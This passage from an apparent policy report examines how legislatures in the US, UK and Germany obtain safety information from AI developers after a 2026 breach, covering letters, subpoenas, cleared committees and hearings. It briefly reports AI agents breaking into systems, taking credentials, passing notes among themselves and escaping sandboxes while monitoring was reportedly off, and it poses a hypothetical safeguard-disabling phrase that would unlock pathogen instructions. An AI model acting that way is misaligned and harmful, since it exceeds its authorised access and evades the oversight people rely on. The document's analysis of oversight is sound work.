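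But the 37-page report answered much of Casar's first question, about the timeline, in more detail than a letter could, so referring a legislator to it isn't evasion in itself. A better test is whether the published material answered his other questions, and Casar (2026) listed nine matters that it did not. OpenAI had acknowledged earlier incidents in May and June in a footnote, but had not said how many there were. It had neither confirmed nor denied reports that monitoring systems were disconnected in earlier tests. It had not released the task prompt, explained how it had classified the models, or told him what became of the credentials the agents took. He gave both companies until 15 September.

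Casar made his request for the logs easier to refuse by asking for their public release, because logs of a successful break-in may contain working exploits and other people's passwords. OpenAI could have redacted the logs or offered to show them to members in private, and Casar could have proposed either. Refusing a private reading would have been much harder to justify on security grounds. Security does not justify withholding a count of incidents or the date of a classification. Casar also asked both companies to guarantee that nothing similar would happen again, a promise no engineer could honestly make.

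Twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI again on 29 October, after the company had dismissed three safety researchers. Their letter contained 11 sets of questions, with answers due on 13 November. Its most serious point about the earlier correspondence, reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), was that OpenAI's reply of 31 August had not mentioned warnings from two of its employees. According to The New York Times, the lawmakers' source, the employees had told executives months before the breach that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives had replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

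Question 6 covered these warnings. The omission does not prove that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone. Whoever drafted the reply may not have known of the warnings, or may have thought the question covered only warnings about an attack like this one, but a careful company would still have mentioned them.

When Casar listed questions OpenAI had not answered on 2 September, he left out the one about warnings, although he described the list as partial and pressed Anthropic on the same point. Members of Congress can easily see when a reply omits a number they requested, but they cannot tell from the reply whether an omitted memo ever existed. They learned what OpenAI's reply had left out from a newspaper with inside sources.

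### Josh Hawley's inquiry

Unlike Casar, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, chaired a subcommittee of the Senate Homeland Security Committee, belonged to the majority party, and called his letter of 9 September the start of an investigation. Senate rules allow subcommittees to issue subpoenas, though each committee decides whether a chair can do so alone. Lying to a formal committee investigation can also be a federal crime, even if the witness is not under oath, but that law does not clearly cover a company's answers to individual members.

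Solender and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, first reported that Hawley had sent OpenAI 16 questions, with answers due on 1 October. He asked for a timestamped account of the agents' behaviour and the company's response, and an explanation of why evaluations had continued after the early signs of trouble. According to MeriTalk, he also requested logs, internal communications, source code and the agreements that governed the outside investigators' work. These agreements matter because Hawley objected that the investigators could not query the internal model behind 95% of the attack activity, and that OpenAI had redacted important details about it.

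Other senators wrote at about the same time. Blumenthal (2026), a Connecticut Democrat, asked OpenAI about reports that it had restricted independent auditing, and TechSpot gives his deadline as 24 September. Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, wanted OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information needed to assess its models. OpenAI's spokesman, Nate Evans, answered Hawley and Van Hollen with one statement, carried in ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). He called the incident an important moment for AI safety and said that the company had investigated extensively and published a detailed report. That was true, but Hawley had read the report and was asking about what it left out.

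Mother Jones wrote that OpenAI was unlikely to comply because its reply to the House members had been late and partial. The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, which is a reason for some caution, but the magazine's account of the late reply matches the correspondence.

On 30 September, the day before the deadline, Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing called "Rogue AI". Chris Painter, the president of METR, urged companies and the government to publish more about AI abilities, safeguards and incidents, and several senators agreed. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reported that the hearing ended without agreement on next steps. Hawley used the hearing to promote a bill that would make companies liable for harm when they design agents recklessly. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*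 quoted his prediction that developers facing such liability would "pay a little bit more attention" to how they train their models.

As of early December, neither an answer to the 16 questions nor a congressional subpoena to OpenAI or Anthropic over the breaches appears to have become public. OpenAI may have given the subcommittee documents in private, as companies often do. In a 2025 investigation of AI chatbots and children, Hawley invited companies with proprietary material to negotiate a confidentiality agreement, according to the Office of Senator Hawley's *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, turned down an invitation to testify in the same investigation, according to the Office of Senator Hawley's *ICYMI*. If OpenAI did not answer the 2026 letter, the missed deadline has had no visible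 consequence. A chair's letter puts more pressure on a company than Casar's only if the company believes that a subpoena will follow.

### Subpoenas from prosecutors and agencies

State attorneys general acted sooner and more forcefully. On 4 August, six days before Casar wrote, a group of them ordered OpenAI to preserve its records and warned that a court could penalise the company if it did not. The letter, published by the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General (2026), included a category for all "concerns, complaints, or recommendations" about additional safeguards for testing. That would include the staff warnings that House Democrats raised in October. The order did not give the attorneys general the documents, but it made deleting them riskier.

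Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August to find out whether the company had broken consumer protection law. In mid-September his chief counsel, Katherine Robertson, said the state "certainly hadn't received everything that we sought" (Knowles, 2026, *Katherine Robertson*). Robertson was then running for attorney general and had a reason to sound tough, and a month is a short time to search a company's records for a broad subpoena. Still, like Casar's letter, the subpoena had not produced a complete answer by then.

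California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, issued his subpoena on 30 September as part of a wider inquiry into OpenAI's cybersecurity incidents. OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. The state sued less than seven weeks later. Its allegation that investigators heard of more than 80 incidents, about three times the public count, is the best evidence that legal force brings fuller answers. Casar had asked for a similar count in August and received none.

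Definitions aside, the timing weakens the comparison. OpenAI was still reviewing its models' past behaviour in the autumn, so it probably knew of more incidents by then. In late September, for instance, it disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with the websites of two federal agencies. If the state's figures are right, the later date does not explain why the public count stayed so much lower. Given the disputed accusation of stonewalling, the subpoena may have produced an important number but not other records the state wanted.

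The Federal Trade Commission sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October. PYMNTS's *FTC Subpoenas AI Companies Over Security Breaches Amid Shifting White House Policy* reported that they ran to more than 50 pages each and covered marketing and privacy policies as well as the security incidents. Anything the companies have produced in response remains confidential. The Next Web pointed out that the European Commission has had a different kind of leverage since 2 August, when it became able to order a general-purpose model off the EU market.

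An enforcement subpoena gathers evidence for a prosecutor trying to show that a company broke a particular law. The prosecutor may keep that evidence secret until trial or settle the case without publishing it. Legislators learned of the alleged count of 80 only because California chose to sue and put it in the complaint. But the FTC may not withhold even trade secrets from a congressional committee that formally requests them, so a chair such as Hawley could ask it for any OpenAI documents it holds without subpoenaing OpenAI. Casar, as a minority member, would have a much weaker claim.

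### The Facebook documents of 2018

A committee can sometimes get a foreign company's papers from someone else who holds them. In 2018 the Commons' Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee was investigating disinformation, and Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had repeatedly refused to appear before it. The committee's chair, Damian Collins, learned that Ted Kramer, the founder of a small American app developer called Six4Three, was in London on business. Six4Three was suing Facebook in California for cutting off its access to data, and through the lawsuit it had obtained internal Facebook emails, which the court had sealed.

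The committee ordered Kramer to produce them. The Observer reported that the Serjeant at Arms, the official who enforces the House's orders, went to Kramer's hotel with a final warning and a two-hour deadline. When Kramer did not comply, officials escorted him to Parliament and told him he risked a fine or imprisonment. Kramer later told the Californian court that he had panicked, searched his laptop and copied files onto a USB stick.

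On 5 December the committee published about 250 pages, which showed that Facebook kept giving selected companies access to data about users' friends after restricting it for other apps, and that executives had discussed what the access was worth. Facebook replied that Six4Three had picked the emails to support its own case and that they were misleading without more context. The complaint was reasonable, because one side in a lawsuit had chosen the documents. But Facebook could have supplied the missing context itself, and Zuckerberg had declined to give evidence.

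Several unusual conditions made this possible. An American court had already forced Facebook to hand over the documents, which the committee could never have done itself. The Guardian had reported the lawsuit's main allegations in May, so Collins knew the documents existed and who had them. Kramer was in London, with the files on his laptop. Parliamentary privilege, the rule that courts may not penalise what Parliament does in its proceedings, protected the committee when it published papers that a Californian judge had sealed.

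The last condition was that Kramer believed the threat, even though the House had not jailed anyone for 138 years and Cummings had defied the same committee a few months earlier. A company with lawyers on call would have told the Serjeant at Arms that it needed time, and its executive would have flown home. Obeying also got Kramer into trouble with the judge in California, who was angry that he had broken the seal and ordered him to hand over his laptop for forensic examination.

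Any lawyer in a case against an AI developer can now advise clients not to take sealed files to London. A committee would also struggle to get developers' papers from other people who hold them. METR's investigators worked at OpenAI's offices and may have taken few records away. Irregular has test records from both OpenAI and Anthropic, but a committee would have to find one of its staff in the UK with the files. If an evaluator did surrender a client's records, developers might stop sharing records with evaluators, and outside testing would suffer. AISI probably holds the largest collection of such material within the Commons' reach, but to obtain it a committee would need a majority of the House to vote against the government.

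## Scrutiny in secret: cleared committees, closed sessions and reading rooms

Ministers and companies often refuse to give documents to a committee because they expect the documents to become public. Legislatures have long dealt with the same objection from intelligence services by letting a few members read secret material if they agree not to disclose it. Such a committee might be able to see AISI's information about unreleased models without a vote of the whole House of Commons. Its ability to use that information would depend on who picks its members, what they have a right to see, who can refuse them access, who controls what they publish and who employs their staff.

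### Cleared committees in Britain, the United States and Germany

The UK's Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC), which works under the *Justice and Security Act 2013*, oversees MI5, MI6, the signals agency GCHQ and the intelligence work of several departments. The US Congress has an intelligence committee in each chamber, created in 1976 and 1977 after press reports of domestic spying by the CIA. Until then, legislators had generally trusted the agencies to regulate themselves, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence*. Germany's federal parliament, the Bundestag, has a Parliamentary Oversight Panel.

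| | UK | US | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the members | The prime minister nominates nine, after consulting the leader of the opposition, and each House appoints its own | Party leaders in each chamber | The Bundestag elects them by an absolute majority |
| What they have a right to see | Policy, spending and administration; operations only under conditions | All intelligence activities, on which agencies must keep them "fully and currently informed" | The services' general activities and any event of particular significance |
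| Who can refuse | A secretary of state | In practice the president, by citing sensitive sources and methods | The government, which must give its reasons |
| Who controls publication | The prime minister can exclude material | The committee can vote to publish; if the president objects, the full chamber decides | Two-thirds of the members present can allow a public assessment |
| Who employs the staff | The Cabinet Office | The committees | The Bundestag |

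A British prime minister can keep a difficult legislator off the Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC), because Parliament can appoint only the prime minister's nominees. The prime minister has less control over who leads the committee, since its members elect their own chair. In July 2020 they chose Julian Lewis over the candidate whom Boris Johnson, then prime minister, was widely reported to favour, and Johnson's party expelled Lewis from its parliamentary group the same day. Where parliament chooses the members itself, the majority can keep opposition parties out. In 2025 the German Bundestag rejected the nominees of the far-right AfD and of the Left for its intelligence oversight panel, which left the Greens as the only opposition party on it.

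The ISC's rights are weakest on operations. It can examine a particular operation if the prime minister agrees that the matter is nationally significant and no longer under way, if the prime minister asks it to, or if the agency volunteers the information. A similar rule for AI would keep legislators from examining the models that matter most, because a model on sale is still in operation.

Before 2013 the head of a British intelligence agency could refuse to give sensitive information to Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee. Now only a secretary of state can refuse, and must answer for the decision in Parliament. The minister may withhold information on grounds of national security, as well as anything the minister could properly refuse to an ordinary select committee, which might include a company's commercial secrets.

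The Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament is slow to publish its reports. Its *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025) describes the steps. Officials check the facts, then the agencies ask for redactions. If the committee rejects a request and the agency still expects serious damage, the head of the agency must argue the case in person. The prime minister then reads the report and can exclude anything that would hinder the agencies' work. Asterisks mark every cut in the published version. The committee finished its report on Iran in November 2023 and published it in July 2025. An election interrupted the work for half of 2024, but even without one the process would be too slow for a warning about an AI model.

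In 2026 the Commons showed that this arrangement is a choice. It ordered the government to publish its papers on the appointment of Peter Mandelson as ambassador to Washington, and let the ISC decide which passages to withhold for reasons of national security or international relations. Officials confirmed in writing that nobody in government could overrule the committee (Bennett, *PM cannot overrule committee on release of Mandelson papers, officials confirm*). The Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament (2026) announced in March that it had considered and approved one proposed redaction. By May it had ruled on 337 documents. It then complained in public that the government was redacting too much on other grounds and was withholding a vetting file without authority (Paul, *Redactions to Mandelson files ‘too broad’, says watchdog*). The committee still had this role in November,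 when Little (2026), the Cabinet Office's top official, wrote to the chair that police had cleared more documents for release and that some might need the committee's decision.

The Mandelson papers are good evidence that cleared legislators can be trusted to decide what to publish. They don't show as clearly that a government would agree to this as a standing rule, because the Commons had already voted for disclosure and the committee had authority only over the papers that ministers referred to it.

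American committees always have some of this power, and they can use it selectively. In January 2018 the House committee voted along party lines to release a Republican memo that attacked the FBI's surveillance of a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. The FBI had "grave concerns" about the memo's accuracy, but Trump did not object, and the memo came out on 2 February. The Democrats' rebuttal came out three weeks later.

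The ISC's annual report presents its staffing as a crisis. The Cabinet Office employs the committee's staff, although the committee oversees two Cabinet Office units. When Parliament widened the committee's remit in 2013, it was supposed to have about 15 staff and £1.84 million a year. For 2024/25 the Cabinet Office gave it nine staff and £1.425 million. Both units had more than doubled in size since 2013. The committee wrote that its staff had worked under "exceptional pressure" and that it had at times been unable to carry out its legal duties.

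This is one side's account of a budget dispute, but the government has since conceded much of it. According to Parallel Parliament's *Lord Mandelson* (2026), the chair, Lord Beamish, told the Lords in February that the committee had met the prime minister in 2025, for the first time in ten years, and that its budget had then gone up. Talks about moving the staff out of the Cabinet Office were continuing.

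Members of Congress do not need security clearances, but committee staff do. The Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026) explains that representatives swear an oath not to disclose classified information without the House's authority, while senators swear no such oath. Each member can have only two cleared personal aides, and representatives' aides may not see the most tightly held category of intelligence. A representative who wants advice on that intelligence must therefore rely on committee staff whom the chair has approved for clearance.

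The American record also bears on whether legislators leak. *Congress Must Strengthen National Security Oversight*, by the watchdog group POGO, cites former CIA director George Tenet as saying that 95% of leaks come from the executive branch. This is one official's estimate, and far more people hold secrets in the executive branch than in Congress. James Wolfe, the Senate committee's former head of security, pleaded guilty in 2018 to lying to the FBI about his contacts with reporters. POGO cites his prosecution as proof that staff who mishandle secrets face swift punishment, but prosecutors never charged him with leaking classified information.

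### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

Between 1946 and 1977 Congress had a cleared committee for atomic energy, then a dangerous new technology. In September 1945, a month after the bombing of Hiroshima, Senator Arthur Vandenberg proposed that both chambers study the technology together. The House did not act on his plan, but in 1946 Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian agency, and an 18-member joint committee to oversee it.

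The law required the AEC to keep the committee "fully and currently informed" of all its activities. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* calls the committee one of the most powerful in the history of Congress and gives several reasons. It alone handled bills on nuclear matters, civilian or military, and no other permanent joint committee in modern times has been able to write legislation. It also saw restricted data that other committees could not see, and guarded this access jealously. Few other members of Congress had the facts to challenge its judgement.

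Critics thought the committee too close to the programme it oversaw. POWER's *Too Dumb to Meter, Part 3*, a book chapter in a trade magazine, argues that it blurred the line between legislature and executive. The AEC both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, and a history published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which later took over the safety work, notes that the AEC gave most of its attention and resources to weapons and promotion. The committee had the same mix of duties. Stanford University's *Joint Committee on Atomic Energy*, a library guide to its hearings, credits it with a significant role in encouraging peaceful uses of atomic energy. A committee that has promoted reactors has a reason to play down news that they are dangerous.

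Its secrecy also limited what the rest of Congress knew. A 1974 White House file, held by the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, records that many members felt inadequately informed about nuclear matters despite the committee's numerous unclassified reports. The committee backed a bill that would have required it to report to Congress every year.

The committee's admirers usually defend it by crediting it with the decision to develop the hydrogen bomb, with saving the nuclear submarine Nautilus from hostile admirals and with most of the domestic nuclear power programme. These achievements show that it had influence, but they are all successes in building things, so they tend to support the critics.

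A dispute over a reactor near Detroit makes a better defence. In June 1956 the AEC's own safety advisers reported that they could not be confident the planned Fermi reactor would be safe at its site. The AEC kept the report confidential, but one of its commissioners mentioned the advice to the joint committee. The AEC offered the committee a copy on condition that members keep it confidential, and the chairman, Clinton Anderson, refused. The AEC approved construction in August anyway. In 1957 the committee secured a law requiring the AEC to hold public hearings on reactor applications and publish its advisers' reports on them. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though nobody was hurt.

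Anderson got the safety advice made public, along with advice on later reactors, by turning down a secret copy. He also had political reasons to fight, as a Democrat who favoured publicly owned power and was feuding with the AEC's Republican chairman, Lewis Strauss.

The committee exposed less when its relations with the AEC were warmer. In 1965 researchers working for the AEC calculated that the worst accident at a large reactor might kill up to 45,000 people. The AEC told the committee only in general terms that an accident could be worse than an earlier study had estimated. The chairman by then was Chet Holifield, a firm supporter of nuclear power. The figures did not become public until 1973, when a lawyer threatened to sue under FOIA.

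Congress broke up the AEC in the mid-1970s and abolished the committee in 1977. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission suggested the committee as a model for overseeing intelligence, but Congress did not take up the idea. In Roll Call's *Panel That Folded in 1977 Is Suddenly Hot Again* (2004), a senior Republican Senate aide said that the old committee "wasn't really that effective" and that a new one would weaken oversight. The aide was anonymous and worked for a chamber that would have lost power to a joint committee.

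Congress kept the right to information when it abolished the joint committee. Under the provision reproduced in OpenJurist's *TITLE 42*, the energy secretary and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must keep every committee with jurisdiction over their work fully and currently informed. This right is probably the part of the model most worth copying for AI. The joint committee became too friendly to the industry because of its duty to promote nuclear power, not because of its right to information, and no other committee could correct it because it had a monopoly on restricted data.

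### Closed sessions and reading rooms

Closed sessions need no security clearance. A committee can hear a witness in private, or a ministry can let members read a document under supervision. Members usually keep what they learn confidential because the committee's rules or a signed promise require it, whereas clearance rests on vetting or on secrecy laws that carry criminal penalties. Closed sessions are therefore easier to arrange and to adapt to commercial secrets.

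Closed sessions can also replace a public hearing that ought to take place. Jonathan Powell, the British prime minister's national security adviser, did not appear in public before Parliament's joint committee on national security strategy between his appointment in November 2024 and March 2026. All his predecessors had, although their work, like his, was partly secret. After pressure from MPs, ministers let him testify in private, according to *Szorul a hurok Keir Starmer nyaka körül* (2026), the Hungarian newspaper Magyar Nemzet's summary of a Telegraph story. The committee still complained that it had been unable to question him publicly about how the government was carrying out its policy.

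A reading room may reveal little, as the European Parliament found with Covid-19 vaccine contracts. The European Commission signed these contracts with drug companies in 2020 and 2021 on behalf of member states. In January 2021 it let members of the European Parliament (MEPs) read one of them, with the German company CureVac. They had to sign a confidentiality agreement and leave their phones outside, and they had less than an hour to read the contract. The Commission had blacked out important passages, and MEPs complained that they could not see the price or the liability terms.

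MEPs could do little about the redactions as legislators, so several Green members requested the contracts under the EU's law on public access to documents, which any citizen can use. They sued when the Commission again released only redacted copies. In July 2024 the General Court, the EU's second-highest court, ruled partly in their favour in *Auken and Others v Commission*. It held that the Commission had not shown how fuller access to the indemnification clauses, under which governments would cover companies' liability for harmful side effects, would damage the companies' commercial interests. It also found that the Commission should have disclosed the identities of negotiators who had declared they had no conflicts of interest, because the MEPs had shown a specific public interest in checking those declarations.

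The Commission kept other parts of the contracts secret with the court's approval, and it appealed against the rest of the ruling. The judgment also came three and a half years after the first visits to the reading room, when most Europeans had long been vaccinated. Still, under the route open to ordinary citizens, the Commission had to justify each kind of redaction and a judge could reject its reasons, neither of which was true of the reading room. A reading room for AI safety records would need some equivalent, such as an independent official who compares the redacted copy with the original, or members would again depend on whoever made the redactions.

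### Closed briefings by AI developers in 2026

AI developers have already begun to brief legislators in private. On 18 March Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, met members of both parties from the House Homeland Security Committee behind closed doors. According to *Anthropic's Clark Briefs Lawmakers Amid Suit* (Thomas, 2026), they discussed how rivals can copy advanced models and how sensitive technology crosses borders. Anthropic was then suing the government over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, but the meeting touched on the dispute only briefly.

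In April, Anthropic and OpenAI separately gave the same committee's staff classified briefings on their new models and the implications for cybersecurity. Anews' *OpenAI, Anthropic brief US House Committee over new AI models* (2026) reported that these were among the first such briefings the companies had given to Congress. At another briefing that week, members watched demonstrations of models with their safeguards removed, and one congressman afterwards called what he had seen "very scary".

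Legislators can learn a good deal from a briefing like this, but the company chooses the subject and the timing. OpenAI's agents did not begin leaving notes for one another until May, so the April session could not have covered them, and OpenAI had no duty to return to the committee when the notes began. On 22 July, the day after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face breach, Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Altman to Brief US Officials on Next Wave of AI Models* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive would brief officials and lawmakers the following week on the company's coming models. In August, the leaders of one of the committee's own subcommittees had to ask OpenAI for a briefing on the breach.

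Parts of private briefings also become public. On 11 June Senator Mark Warner, the vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a public hearing that Anthropic's Mythos model had broken into nearly all of the government's classified systems within hours, citing General Joshua Rudd, the head of the National Security Agency. *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026) later reported a narrower account from an unnamed official. The official said that the model had identified certain weaknesses within hours, during tests that Anthropic and the intelligence agencies ran together, but that this did not mean it had been able to exploit them in that time.

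By then Warner's sentence had spread online as news of a real attack. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* explains that he was describing an authorised exercise and wanted faster testing of models before release. Finding a weakness is very different from breaking in, and outsiders cannot tell which happened because neither the agency nor Anthropic would comment. Warner revealed no technical detail that would help an attacker, so the episode is poor evidence that legislators are a security risk. But the public was given a frightening conclusion without the evidence needed to interpret it.

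There are few proposals for a more permanent arrangement for AI, and none of the three countries' legislatures appears to have created a cleared committee for developers' safety records. The need for one is growing, at least in Washington. In June Donald Trump signed an order under which developers can volunteer their most advanced models for government vetting for up to a month before release. Many details of the process are confidential, according to *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026), so only legislators with access to confidential information can check it.

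### Whether the intelligence model suits AI companies

The argument for copying the intelligence committees is that AI developers resemble intelligence agencies, since both hold dangerous secrets and have reasons to hide their mistakes. But an intelligence agency answers to a minister who can order it to open its files, while no minister can order Larkfield to do so unless a law allows it.

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy oversaw private reactors through the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). After 1954 private companies could own reactors, but they needed a licence from the AEC, so the AEC held their safety documents, and it had to keep the committee informed. A cleared committee for AI would similarly depend on a public body that already held developers' safety files.

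In Britain that body would be AISI, and the ISC could probably gain access to its work without a new law. The 2013 Act allows the prime minister and the committee to add government work on security matters to the committee's remit by written memorandum. The committee has complained for years that this memorandum is out of date, and a minister confirmed in April that the Cabinet Office was reviewing it, according to Parallel Parliament's *Intelligence and Security Committee* (2026). Ministers might argue that some of AISI's research has nothing to do with national security, but their decision to rename it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute in 2025 might weaken that argument. Even with access, the committee would see only what developers had chosen to show AISI, so it would not see Larkfield's memo about rushed testing unless Larkfield had handed it over.

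Most leading developers are also foreign to most legislatures, and a foreign government can cut off information. In June the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours*, AISI lost access along with banks and government agencies in allied countries, although allies could still use an earlier version. A British committee with full rights over AISI would have learned nothing new about those models while the ban lasted.

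The 2013 Act also counts information from a foreign government as sensitive if that government does not consent to its disclosure, and a minister can then withhold it from the ISC on national security grounds. If American testers shared a result with AISI in confidence, the US government could in effect keep it from the committee by refusing consent. Congress does not have this problem with OpenAI or Anthropic, so a cleared committee makes more sense in the US than in the UK or Germany.

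The comparison with intelligence oversight is weakest on classification. Intelligence committees handle material that the state has classified, but much of what Larkfield wants to hide is valuable or embarrassing but unclassified. The oath that American representatives swear covers only classified information, so a representative who read Larkfield's memo in private would be free to describe it afterwards unless a committee rule or an agreement with the company forbade it.

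British law creates the opposite problem, because passing the memo to the ISC would give it a claim to secrecy that it almost entirely lacks in Larkfield's files. The ISC may publish material it receives in private, classified or not, only in its reports, which the prime minister checks first. He can exclude only what would hinder the work of the agencies or of other security bodies within the committee's remit. If AISI came within that remit, he could argue that publishing the memo would discourage developers from working with AISI.

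Scrutiny by people with security clearance therefore suits only a small part of a developer's records, mainly details that would help someone build a weapon or break into a computer, and the results of secret government tests. A closed session would be enough for a training method, and a committee could discuss the memo in public.

### A cleared member who learns that a model is unsafe

Suppose the ISC's remit has grown to include AISI, and an ISC member reads a classified test result about Larkfield's chatbot, which millions of people use. AISI has found that a certain phrase switches off the chatbot's safeguards, and that it will then explain how to make a pathogen more contagious. Larkfield disputes the result and keeps selling the chatbot. The Official Secrets Act forbids the member to reveal what she has read.

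A committee member can start by persuading her colleagues to question AISI and the responsible minister. The committee can also send the prime minister a separate report with everything he would cut from a public one, and tell Parliament that it has left something out. It may share information with people it believes will not publish it, perhaps including a regulator, if the Official Secrets Act permits this. It can publish the information if the prime minister agrees that disclosure would not harm security work.

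Every effective option the member has depends on somebody in government. The prime minister could press Larkfield to withdraw the chatbot, but AISI cannot order it to. If he does nothing, perhaps because he wants Larkfield to build a data centre in Britain, she can do little except propose a law on chatbots or resign, and she cannot explain why the law is urgent or why she is resigning.

She could hint, as the American senators Ron Wyden and Mark Udall did in 2011. Both sat on the Intelligence Committee, and they warned that the public would be angry to learn how the government had secretly interpreted a surveillance law. They broke no rule, and they were right, but hardly anyone outside Congress could work out what they meant until Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, leaked the details two years later. A vague warning about an unnamed chatbot would probably be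 just as hard to understand, while a precise one might send people looking for the phrase.

A legislator could also put her objections in writing. After a secret briefing on a surveillance programme in 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller sent Vice-President Dick Cheney a handwritten letter of concern, noting that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult his staff. He kept a sealed copy. The letter did not stop the programme, but it protected his reputation when the programme became public in 2005.

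If she told the House of Commons what she knew, parliamentary privilege would probably protect her from prosecution, but the disclosure would still be improper and the House could remove her from the committee. Senator Mike Gravel relied on the American version of parliamentary privilege in 1971, when he read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record. Canada's law on its equivalent committee, passed in 2017, stops members from claiming parliamentary privilege if they face prosecution for revealing secrets.

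She would be better placed in Germany, where the panel can publish an assessment of a particular event if two-thirds of the members present agree. Any member who disagrees can then publish a dissent. She would still need to win over members of the governing parties. In Congress, she could ask her committee to approve disclosure by majority vote. If the president objected, another majority vote could send the matter to the full chamber.

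The exact phrase that unlocks Larkfield's chatbot should stay secret until engineers have fixed the flaw, but the rules could treat the failed safety test separately. Disclosing only that the chatbot failed a serious test and is still on sale would help an attacker much less, though it might prompt some to search for the phrase. A law could give the minister, say, 14 days to act on a cleared committee's warning, which would also give Larkfield time to repair the chatbot. If the minister did not act, the committee could publish only the test failure, its date and the fact that the chatbot was still on sale.

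## Scrutiny in public: hearings, published letters and mandatory publication

A legislator who learns in confidence that Larkfield's chatbot failed a safety test is not allowed to tell voters. If Larkfield's head of policy admits the failure at an open hearing, voters, rivals and journalists hear of it at the same time as the committee and can act on it without permission. Larkfield will prepare its witness with this in mind.

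Public scrutiny takes three main forms. At an open hearing, legislators question witnesses in person and can press them when they avoid a question. In a published letter, legislators put their questions in writing, and if the committee also publishes the reply, anyone can check which questions the company answered. Mandatory publication is a legal duty to release a class of documents, such as safety studies, whether or not a legislator has asked for them.

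### How publicity can draw out information

Committees hope that companies will answer to avoid looking as if they have something to hide. This works only if the public hears about refusals. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* recommended naming developers that refused AISI access, but Narayan later named none, so any developer that had refused avoided the embarrassment.

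Other people can also contradict a public answer. A former employee may remember a test differently, a rival may use a safeguard the witness calls impractical, and a researcher may notice that a benchmark does not support the company's claim. They cannot correct what a company tells a committee in private because they do not hear it.

Legislators who cannot judge one company's answer on its own can learn something by asking several companies the same question. In September 2025 the Commons Treasury Committee wrote to Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google Cloud, Meta, Microsoft UK and OpenAI about the AI they supply to financial firms, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Microsoft UK, Meta asked about AI use in finance* (2025). The Treasury Committee (2025) published the providers' replies together on 9 October. These letters were about finance, but the same method applied to dangerous abilities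 would show which developers count the times their models escape a sandbox and which only describe their values.

### Letters that anyone can read

On 4 September 2026, Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan about the Hugging Face breach and Matt Clifford's two jobs. She asked what reporting requirements applied to incidents like the breach, whether they were adequate, and whether the government still considered voluntary commitments sufficient. She gave him two weeks to reply and said she intended to publish both letters. This warning makes an empty reply more embarrassing, but it may also make the officials who draft the reply more guarded, because they know developers will read it.

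Three days later Liam Byrne, who chaired the Business and Trade Committee, published a letter to Henry de Zoete, the director of AISI, a public body. Byrne (2026) complained in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* that the institute had left a meeting request unconfirmed for almost two months and had then proposed a date in the party conference recess, when members would be away. De Zoete gave evidence to the committee five weeks after the letter. He might have come anyway, but the earlier request had not produced a usable date all summer.

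Legislators can publish letters without a committee's backing, though the recipient then has less reason to reply. In August 2025, 63 British parliamentarians signed the *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), which the campaign group PauseAI organised to press Google DeepMind to honour its safety commitments. Baroness Kidron, quoted alongside the letter, wanted to know the timeline of testing and who had tested the model. Google DeepMind could have given both facts in a sentence or two without exposing a trade secret.

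Sometimes a minister releases more than a committee could have obtained. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, appeared before the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of other committees, and read out parts of a letter AISI had sent him that weekend. According to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*, the institute believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's capacity to oversee and control them. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* announced that Burnham had asked AISI to publish the letter.

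The public heard the advice within days, whereas the Intelligence and Security Committee's report on Iran took 20 months to appear. But Burnham chose to release the advice, which supported his plan to seek an international agreement on AI during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. He would have had much less reason to read out a letter that criticised his policy.

### The British hearing of October 2026

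The main British hearing on frontier AI grew out of an inquiry into AI's effects on business and jobs. The Business and Trade Committee had heard from academics, employers, trade unions and a Microsoft executive before Byrne welcomed ministers to the inquiry's "final panel" on 8 July (*Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). Hugging Face announced its breach eight days later.

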